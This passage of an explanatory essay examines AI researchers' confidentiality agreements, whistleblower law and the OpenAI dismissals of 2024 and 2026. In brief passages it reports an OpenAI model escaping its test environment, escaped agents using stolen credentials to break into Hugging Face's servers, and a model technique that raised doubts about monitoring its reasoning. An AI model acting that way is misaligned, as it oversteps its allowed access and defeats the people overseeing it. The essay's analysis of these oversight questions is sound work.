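The company may have been right to dismiss someone and still be unable to prove it publicly. If a colleague gave investigators messages in which an executive mistreated him, the messages could be conclusive, but publishing them would expose a man who had asked only for help. Blacking out his name might not protect him, since others at the company could recognise the conversation. In a case about confidential research, the best proof that a document was sensitive is the document itself. If a lab fired Dana for copying instructions for defeating its safeguards, it could hardly publish those instructions to justify firing her.

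Outsiders should not treat a lab's refusal to publish the evidence as a sign that there is none, but they can reasonably expect the lab to say more about the process. It can often disclose when it received a complaint, whether someone outside the chain of command investigated it, and whether the decision-makers knew about the employee's safety concerns, all without identifying the complainant or describing the research. Many companies will decline to disclose even that on legal advice, so the refusal is only weak evidence against them. But a lab that wants outsiders to believe a general denial can use these facts to support it, and OpenAI's quoted statement on Beiermeister included none of them.

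## What can a former employee say, and what stops them?

A company can usually choose how much to say about a departure. The person who left may want to talk but be unable to because of a promise they made when they joined, a document they signed when they left, or money they could still lose. Some of these restraints apply however the job ended, while others mainly affect people the company fired.

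### Contracts, money and legal advice

AI researchers typically sign a confidentiality agreement when they join a lab, promising not to disclose its non-public information. The agreement still applies after they resign or are dismissed. Dana could tell a reporter that her lab is reckless, because that is her opinion, but she could not describe the skipped test or hand over her memo. Her criticism would therefore sound vague even though her complaint is specific.

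A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the employer, even with true or public information. If Dana had signed one, she could not call the lab reckless, though she could still praise it. Companies often ask departing employees for this promise, whether they resigned or were dismissed. Employees normally have no duty to agree, so the company has to offer or threaten something.

A company may offer a fired employee severance pay in return for a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over how the company treated them. If Dana takes three months' pay on those terms, her case will never reach discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, so the lab's emails about her will stay private. People who resign seldom get severance unless they negotiate their exit.

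Equity can discourage both dismissed employees and those who resigned from speaking. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar units that are earned, or "vest", over several years. People who leave usually lose their unvested equity whether they resigned or were dismissed, so the company can't threaten to take it away later, but it can offer to let some of it vest if they sign an agreement. Vested equity is supposed to belong to the employee, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell without the company's cooperation. A former researcher with a million dollars in unsold units has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if no contract requires it.

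Legal advice to stay quiet mostly affects fired researchers, since they are more likely to have a claim. Someone who resigned over a lab's general direction usually has none. If Dana tells a podcast one thing and later says another under oath, she could hurt her case, just as a changed explanation could hurt the lab's. She might also accidentally reveal something confidential and face a claim herself. An outsider who hears nothing from her for a year can't tell whether she is preparing to sue, has settled, or accepts the lab's reason.

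### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had been using several of these restraints together. It asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, in an agreement whose existence they could not acknowledge. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024).

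Non-disparagement clauses are common, but OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. Staff could sell their OpenAI equity units only in sales the company organised, and some former employees worried that it would exclude them from the next one.

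Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned that spring and refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company later backed down, but he could not have known that it would.

Sam Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he "did not know this was happening and i should have".

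Vox responded with leaked documents, including a separation letter in which OpenAI told staff they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. Two senior executives had signed the letter, and the chief operating officer had signed the non-disparagement agreement, according to the part of Vox's report reposted by mhlakhani (2024). Altman himself had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that handled the equity, and those papers gave the company sweeping power over employees' holdings.

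Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said the documents suggested that Altman did know. His signature is good evidence that he had the chance to know. But executives sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't prove he knew how his staff were using the power when people left.

OpenAI then reversed the policy. In a memo to former employees, seen by CNBC and quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, it wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement terms and to drop them from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and outsiders would most like to hear their opinions.

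OpenAI may well be right that it never took anyone's equity. The threat could still deter criticism, because an employee deciding in 2023 whether to criticise the company had only the letter to go on.

Before May 2024, few people who had resigned from OpenAI criticised it, but their silence was much weaker evidence that all was well than an outsider might have thought. A researcher who left in alarm and signed the exit agreement would have sounded like one who left for personal reasons, since both could post a few warm lines and say nothing else. Outsiders could not allow for the agreement's effect, because the people bound by it could not mention it.

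The silence did not show that former staff were secretly alarmed either. Most people who leave a job have little wish to attack their old employer, and former OpenAI staff did not all start criticising the company once it released them. Few of them announced that they were free to speak, so for some time readers could not be sure who was still bound.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found their charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the *New York Times* was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain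 why the group didn't say more. Kokotajlo had avoided the non-disparagement clause by refusing to sign, but that did not free him to publish what he had learned at work. The explanation is plausible, although a group with nothing more to reveal could also have cited confidentiality.

### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces private-sector employees' right to act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a case about a hospital, it ruled that an employer breaks the law by offering a severance agreement that broadly bans disparagement and forbids disclosing the terms, even if the employee doesn't sign it. Open Casebook's *Protected Concerted Activity* reproduces the decision.

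The ruling appears to be still in force in early December 2026, but it may not last. The Board applied it again on 7 April in *Prime Communications*, declining to reconsider it because the Board lacked the three-member majority it traditionally requires to overturn a precedent, according to Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* (2026). Since a new member took office on 17 August, the Board has had three Republicans and one Democrat, Brightmine (2026) reported. On 26 August its general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed *McLaren Macomb* first among the precedents she wants to challenge. She has already asked the Board to overrule it in a pending case, *Valley Radiology*, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026). The new majority made its first reversal in September, but that concerned the discipline of workers who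 lose their temper on picket lines (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*).

*McLaren Macomb* would help only some AI researchers anyway. The underlying right belongs to non-supervisory employees, with or without a union, and concerns pay and working conditions (Thompson Coburn, 2026), so a team leader may not have it. Dana could argue that a complaint about managers punishing staff who raise concerns is about working conditions, but that would be harder to argue for a warning that the lab's next model could help someone build a weapon.

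California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, covers supervisors too. An employer may not use a separation agreement to stop someone disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and anything else the person reasonably believes is illegal. The employer must also tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so. The act applies to resignations as well as dismissals, and it doesn't restrict whom the person may tell, so a former employee could describe harassment to a newspaper. The company may still protect its trade secrets, and the act doesn't protect criticism of lawful conduct.

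### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, includes whistleblower rules written for AI labs. AGORA's database of AI legislation includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The rules apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They protect a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

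The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

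The employee can instead report that the lab has broken SB 53's rules on safety practices. This could matter more in practice, because the law makes some of a lab's own promises legally binding. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Dana's large lab had promised in its published framework to run the test in her memo, skipping it could be a violation, and her memo could be a protected report. If only an internal guideline required the test, she would probably have to show a catastrophic danger.

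Under SB 53, the employee may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. The lab may not retaliate, or use a policy or contract to block such a report. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* stresses the limit on contracts, since a broad exit agreement could otherwise have undone the protection. But SB 53 alone would not prevent a lab that leaves those channels open from asking a departing researcher not to criticise it on social media.

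An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask a judge for an order stopping it while the case continues, and recover lawyers' fees if she wins. The burden of proof favours the employee. Dana would first have to show that her protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The lab would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A lab with mixed motives could therefore lose if its case about the laptop was only plausible.

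Critics mainly object that the law covers too few people and disclosures. It defines a covered employee as one responsible for handling these risks, and doesn't mention contractors or former employees. An engineer who finds a dangerous result while doing other work may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still protects that engineer for reporting a suspected violation of SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that involves no violation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) gives the law more credit, particularly for making labs tell staff about their rights and for protecting internal reports.

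SB 53's high threshold also excludes many serious worries. For example, Ryan Beiermeister reportedly objected that OpenAI could not keep sexual material away from teenagers, but that is not a catastrophic risk under the law's definition.

Outsiders may learn almost nothing from even a protected report. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. The public could therefore read a resigning researcher's cheerful farewell post without learning that the researcher had also reported a grave problem to the state.

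### Congress, New York and the European Union

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps nationally. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It was still there in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, but in August they still described it as a proposal.

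The bill would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and it would not be limited to frontier developers. An employee could report a "substantial and specific danger" without showing that anyone had broken a law or that 50 people might be hurt. Someone who won a retaliation case could get their job back and double their lost pay. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, backs the bill but wants it to protect more people.

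A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower rules. It would also restrict state regulation for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Until Congress passes one of these proposals, federal protection depends mostly on older laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that an employee might be able to use the Dodd-Frank Act, for example, if a lab violated securities law when marketing its technology to investors.

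New York's general whistleblower law is broader than most states' because it also covers some dangers that aren't illegal. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The state's law on large AI developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

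Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered people who report violations of the act since 2 August 2026. The directive protects former workers and contractors, and it requires an employer who punishes someone after a report to justify doing so. Unlike SB 53, it can also protect a person who goes public. Usually that person must first report to the authorities and see no adequate action within a set period, but they may go public at once if they reasonably believe the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. An employee in Dublin or Paris can rely on these rules much more confidently than one in San Francisco.

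### Lawful dangers, outside researchers and the press

Much of the conduct that worries safety researchers is legal. For example, a lab can train a more capable model before anyone knows how to control it, or give its safety team less computing power than it promised. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws deal with illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were "not yet regulated" (quoted by LawAI).

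Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. To be protected under SB 53, the employee would have needed to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that the lab was breaking its published commitments.

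Legal protection depends on who receives a disclosure as well as what it is about. SB 53 does not list journalists, academics or nonprofit evaluators such as METR among the people to whom a covered employee may report. An employee who gives the same document to the attorney general and to an outside researcher may therefore be protected only for the first disclosure. There is a reasonable argument for the limit, since a document about a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it, and officials can be required to keep it secret. But outsiders mostly learn about labs from journalists and independent researchers, so the law gives the least protection to the disclosures outsiders are most likely to see.

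### Who speaks and who stays silent

Speaking out is risky, so the former employees we hear from are not typical of everyone who leaves (a selection effect). A researcher with savings can more easily afford to lose equity or pay a lawyer than one with a mortgage and a work visa. Kokotajlo risked a fortune, and Jacob Coxon gave up equity when he left Anthropic, but an outsider can't assume that colleagues who kept their equity were content.

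Former employees are also more likely to be heard if they are well known. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, gave his side on a podcast, while a less well-known engineer might struggle to interest a reporter. A grievance also makes people more willing to talk. Someone whose employer has accused them of misconduct may need to respond publicly to get another job, whereas someone who resigned quietly usually has no need to.

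Suppose 40 researchers leave a lab over two years. The lab fired four of them, all of whom had raised safety concerns. The other 36 resigned, 12 of them because they thought the lab was unsafe. The lab therefore fired a quarter of the 16 departing researchers who had concerns. All four fired researchers go public, but only four of the 12 who resigned over safety do. A newspaper reader then hears from only half of the 16 critics, four who were fired and four who resigned, and might conclude that critics there are as likely to be fired as to resign.

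Settlements can instead lead the public to underestimate how many dismissals were unjust. A lab has the most reason to offer a large settlement to the fired researcher with the strongest evidence against it, and it may require silence in return. If this happens often, the fired researchers who are still free to talk will tend to have weaker cases than those who settled. Nobody outside the labs knows how many such settlements there are.

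An outsider can at least ask a former researcher what they signed. After Vox's report, one former OpenAI employee volunteered that he was under no non-disparagement obligation to the company, which made anything he said about it, including praise, more informative. A refusal to answer is harder to interpret, because OpenAI's old agreement would have required people who signed it to refuse.

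## What did later evidence show about OpenAI's dismissals of April 2024?

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The reporters relied on one person with knowledge of the situation and wrote that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Outsiders have since learned a good deal about Aschenbrenner's case, mostly from Aschenbrenner himself, and almost nothing about Izmailov's.

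### The first reports

Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways for people to control AI systems far smarter than themselves. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Altman had returned to the board a month before the firings became public. Readers therefore had a political explanation for the firings before anyone outside OpenAI had heard what the alleged leak was.

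Hemmadi (2024) reported in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*, published on 12 April, that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Silicon UK, citing The Information, added that the firings followed an internal investigation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested the leak might have concerned Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project, because that was the only major recent leak and the two men's work seemed to fit it. The site offered no other evidence, and none seems to have appeared since. Gizmodo wrote that OpenAI had fired both men over leaks "to journalists", but Aschenbrenner later described sharing information with people who weren't journalists. No public account names anyone who received anything from Izmailov.

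### Aschenbrenner's account

In early June 2024 Aschenbrenner gave his side of the dismissal to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He was freer to talk than many former colleagues because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which meant giving up equity worth close to a million dollars.

He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors stealing its models or its most important research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior people, most of whom called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy about this. Human resources gave him an official warning, and someone there told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

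OpenAI fired him months later. A company lawyer first took him aside for a conversation that soon turned hostile. The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, how secure the most advanced systems should be, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked him what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then spoke to a couple of his colleagues and searched his digital records before firing him.

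He said the leak was a document he had written about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster. It still linked to some internal slides, but people outside the company could not open them. When he and others pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI means AI that can match people at most tasks.

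By his account, OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked.

Some of these statements count against Aschenbrenner. He admits that he sent an internal document outside the company, forgot the recipients' names, went over his managers' heads to the board, and was not always diplomatic about security. If he were inventing a story of pure persecution, he would probably have left out the memory lapse.

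He is also a direct witness to what people told him, including the warning and the lawyer's questions. He knows less about what happened elsewhere. He said the board had "apparently" "hassled" the company's leaders about security, which suggests that he heard this from someone else. His belief that the dismissal was political, which the *New York Times* reported a month later, is an inference about other people's motives. He said he was giving OpenAI's explanation of the leak in full, but he gave it in his own words.

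Much of the account could be checked, some of it without OpenAI's help. The three outside researchers could show which version of the document they received. The board members could confirm that he sent them the memo and say whether they complained to management. None of the researchers or board members appears to have spoken publicly about it. The warning is presumably in OpenAI's files.

Aschenbrenner's claim that staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers "all the time" would need evidence from more people. He said he had described his firing to a few dozen former colleagues and all of them thought it was insane. But they heard the story from him, and people who sided with the company may have been less willing to talk to him. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that these colleagues had confirmed that such conversations were normal at OpenAI, but Aschenbrenner reported only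 their reaction to the firing.

### What the security memo had to do with it

Aschenbrenner's most important statement in the interview was that OpenAI told him the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning." When Patel asked what he meant, Aschenbrenner explained that the company was referring to the warning he had received for the memo.

If OpenAI said this, the document alone would have led only to a warning, and Aschenbrenner would have kept his job had he never sent the memo to the board. Outsiders can rarely establish what would have happened without one of the motives when motives are mixed.

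Whether the firing was retaliation is still open to argument. Employers often punish a second offence more severely than a first, and OpenAI's managers may have thought they were doing that here. That defence works only if the first warning was fair. Patel suggested that the company might say Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but Patel found it odd to treat the board as an adversary. Directors are supposed to supervise a company's managers, so telling them about a security weakness is hard to describe as a leak. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI did not include the disclosure to the board in the leaking charge.

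Press accounts have tended to simplify Aschenbrenner's claim. The headline of Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* gives one cause, although the article calls the warning a contributing factor. In a *Fortune* profile, Goldman (2025) wrote that Aschenbrenner considered the memo "the real reason", which would make the leak a pretext. On the podcast, Aschenbrenner called the memo "a major reason". He evidently thinks little of the leaking charge, but what he says OpenAI told him implies that both the leak and the memo led to his dismissal.

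The public evidence does not show why OpenAI was investigating him. By his account, the lawyer questioned him first and the company found the document later, while going through his records. If that order is right, the document cannot have started the investigation. Thezvi called the investigation a fishing expedition. But OpenAI might have been searching several people's files for the source of some other leak, which would also explain why it fired two researchers at about the same time. The lawyer's questions about government involvement in AI fit that explanation less well.

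Whether the document was sensitive is also unclear. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, within four years. That supports Aschenbrenner's view that a date of 2027 or 2028 was not secret. But a public research target is not quite the same as an internal plan for when AGI will arrive. The line also mentioned "not setting timelines for preparedness", which a company might not want outsiders to read. OpenAI's objection could have been sincere even if most people would consider the line harmless.

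### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment, and more than a week after the podcast, thezvi wrote that he had seen no denial. By early July, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois had given one to the *New York Times*, in an article available in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", but that it disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work".

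Read in the ordinary way, the first of these statements contradicts what Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him when it fired him, so either his account is wrong or the company's denial is misleading. Both could be true on a narrower reading, in which the warning he received for taking his concerns to the board led to the firing but the concerns themselves did not. Goldman reports that the denial also covered concerns Aschenbrenner raised with the board, which makes the narrower reading less plausible, though Goldman's wording is a paraphrase.

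The second statement is harder to use because Bourgeois did not say which claims she meant. Goldman writes that OpenAI disputed his account of "the circumstances of his departure", but that is also a paraphrase, and the *Times* quotation refers only to claims about OpenAI's work. In the quoted words, the company did not deny that it had given him a warning or that its lawyer had asked about loyalty. It also did not say what in the document was confidential, or whether it had punished anyone else for sharing something similar.

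OpenAI may have had good legal reasons not to address these points, so its silence is not an admission. But Aschenbrenner's description of the leak is now more than two years old, and OpenAI could contradict some of its details without discussing his motives or anyone's private life. If he had left out something serious, such as a second document, the company would have had some reason to mention it. Its silence is therefore modest evidence that his description is roughly complete.

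### Izmailov's silence

Izmailov does not appear to have given a public account of his firing. In a 2025 biography on his website, he lists his work at OpenAI, including time on the superalignment team, then a short stint at xAI, a research job at Anthropic, and a professorship at New York University starting that autumn. He doesn't say how he left OpenAI, but people rarely mention a dismissal in a professional biography.

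He may have signed an agreement, disliked publicity, or accepted that he broke a rule. His silence fits all of these.

Aschenbrenner's story doesn't establish why OpenAI fired Izmailov. Both names appeared in the same report, but Aschenbrenner did not mention Izmailov when he described his own firing, and nothing public connects Izmailov to the security memo or to the document. OpenAI could have had a strong case against one of them and a weak case against the other. The specific public allegation against Izmailov still rests on one unnamed source in The Information.

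### The breach of 2023

The *Times* article that carried OpenAI's denial was mainly about a theft. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not inform law enforcement, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government and therefore saw no threat to national security. Two unnamed people described all this to the newspaper.

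The *Times* also reported that after the breach, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about the risk of foreign theft. This supports an important part of the background to his story, that he took security concerns to the board and OpenAI had already suffered a theft, which worried some of his colleagues.

The dates cast doubt on the newspaper's claim that this was the breach he had alluded to on the podcast. He told Patel that the security incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, so he must have been working at OpenAI by then. When OpenAI fired him, he had not yet reached his "cliff", when a new employee's first equity vests. If his cliff came after the usual one year, he started no earlier than about the middle of April 2023, after the hack. Patel introduced him as a member of the original superalignment team, which OpenAI launched in July 2023.

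A correction at the end of the podcast transcript adds to the doubt. The transcript once linked the mention of a major security incident to an item that, according to the correction, was not about the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The correction identifies neither the linked item nor the incident he meant. The *Times* reporters may have known something they did not print, but he was more likely talking about a later incident that has never become public.

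Neither possibility does much to explain why OpenAI fired him. The breach makes his worry look reasonable, but the article contains no new evidence about the document, the warning or the final meeting.

### Former colleagues, books and the Musk trial

Goldman interviewed more than a dozen people who knew Aschenbrenner, including former colleagues. One current OpenAI researcher said Aschenbrenner had been willing to anger senior people to an alarming degree. That matches his admission that he had "ruffled some feathers", but it doesn't show whether managers fired him for his manner, his memo or his document.

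Several researchers also told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had openly told Alexandr Wang, then the head of another AI company, how many specialised chips OpenAI had. They said this happened at a holiday party, and two said they overheard it. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied it through representatives. The story might affect how careful an outsider thinks Aschenbrenner was with sensitive information, but Goldman states that the incident had nothing to do with his firing, so it cannot support OpenAI's stated reason.

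Two books from 2025, Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, cover OpenAI and Altman at length. Any passage on the firings in either book is worth tracing to its source. It would be new evidence if it came from an interview with someone who was in the final meeting, but not if it retold Aschenbrenner's account from the podcast.

Several people who had run OpenAI testified under oath in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Former board members criticised Altman's honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Aschenbrenner's memo may have reached some of them, but reporters do not seem to have recorded any testimony about it or about either firing. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a commercial business, as KTVU's *Live updates* explained, so the lawyers had little need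 to ask about the memo or the firings. The criticism of Altman might make someone slightly less willing to trust OpenAI's denials, but it supports neither the leaking charge nor Aschenbrenner's explanation.

### The essay and the fund

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he predicted that AGI would arrive soon and argued that governments were unprepared. It spread widely among investors and officials. He launched a hedge fund with the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman.

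His later success as an investor may be evidence that he understood where AI was heading, but it does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to fire him, as admirers sometimes claim. His managers had to decide in April 2024 what to do about a document and a difficult colleague, and investments he made later do not show what they were thinking.

The fund's returns have also swung wildly. It nearly collapsed in July 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, though it was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reported that by November Aschenbrenner was exploring plans to rebuild it. These returns are not evidence about the firing, since they would have made OpenAI's decision look foolish in June and much wiser by the end of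 July.

His new career matters a little to how far outsiders should trust his account. The podcast helped promote the essay and the fund, so he stood to gain if people believed OpenAI had punished him for being right about security. But he had also given up nearly a million dollars to be able to speak. Some former colleagues suspected that he had begun planning the fund while still at OpenAI, because it appeared so quickly. That could have been a reason to fire him if managers had known, but OpenAI does not appear to have given it as one.

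### Where each claim stands

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told Aschenbrenner it was firing him for leaking | Corroborated | The Information's source and his own account agree |
| He sent an internal document to outside researchers | Corroborated | He admits it |
| The document contained confidential information | Untested | He denies it; OpenAI has not published the document |
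| He sent a security memo to board members | Corroborated | The *Times* reported it independently |
| The early 2023 breach was the incident that prompted him to do so | Probably contradicted | He appears to have joined OpenAI after the breach |
| OpenAI formally warned him over the memo | Untested | Only his account |
| A company lawyer asked about his loyalty | Untested | Only his account |
| Without that warning, OpenAI would not have fired him | Contradicted by OpenAI, otherwise untested | His account of what the company told him, against its spokesperson's denial |
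| Izmailov leaked information | Untested | One unnamed source |

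## What is established about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026?

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in 2026 than about its two dismissals in 2024, because all three researchers have given accounts and the company has replied to them. But at the end of October, members of Congress were still asking what information the three were accused of mishandling.

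The dismissals followed the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI revealed in July 2026. ABC News reported that the escaped agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. METR published the results of its investigation in late August.

### The first reports, 1 October

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the story named neither the researchers nor the organisation. The newspaper later added the researchers' names, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

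OpenAI's own statements were vaguer. It told the *Journal* that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), a spokesperson said they had gone "outside established company procedures", and the company added that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. None of these quotations mentions a safety organisation. The allegation involving one, which most readers would have remembered, therefore came from the *Journal*'s reporting, and OpenAI did not make it in the statements that other outlets quoted.

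OpenAI probably fired the three between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October, since Korbak wrote on 8 October that it had happened the week before. On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor security months before the Hugging Face incident, and that the executives ignored them. The Straits Times carries the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Later reporting traces the investigation to a different article, published four weeks earlier, so the timing doesn't establish that OpenAI was looking for the newspaper's sources. An outsider also shouldn't assume that either employee who gave the warning was among the three.

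### The researchers' letter, 8 October

For a week, only OpenAI's account was public. The three then published their four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. They denied engaging with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied any part in a leak to The Information, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

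The leak concerned Astra, a new OpenAI model. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a technique that raised concerns about whether people could still monitor it this way.

OpenAI had not publicly accused the three of that leak, so their denial suggests that the accusation was already circulating inside the company. So when the *Journal* reported two weeks later that OpenAI suspected a link between the researchers and the Astra article, the company did not appear to have invented the suspicion in response to criticism.

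In the letter, the researchers described the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time". They said Korbak believed he was acting within OpenAI's rules and norms when he communicated closely with outside evaluators. If the rules were changing from week to week, a careful person could have broken one by accident. But this defence is limited, because it describes what Korbak believed about the rules and does not show that he followed them.

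They gave a firmer defence of Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. They wrote that OpenAI executives and board members supported this work, that he checked with his managers throughout, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Several people at OpenAI would know whether this is true and could easily have contradicted it if it were false.

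### Three accounts of the reason

The three also posted separately on X, and their accounts differ enough that an outsider should treat the dismissals as three cases.

Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. Forlini reported that, by Korbak's written account, OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak says the reason he was given was the way he communicated with METR, which it was his job to do.

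In posts reported by Bot Mutiny, Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, wrote that OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She said she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

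Wang's account is the easiest of the three to check. If it is accurate, OpenAI has her request to the IT department and probably a dated message to the executive. Her account is more credible because she described records that the company could use against her. Even with those records, OpenAI might say that she opened more than one email or kept the access longer than she admits, but it has not said so in any of the statements reported in October.

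Wang also warned colleagues that they could be next "without being told why". This seems to conflict with her statement that OpenAI gave her a reason. She may have meant that the company gave her no details and nothing in writing, a complaint all three researchers have made.

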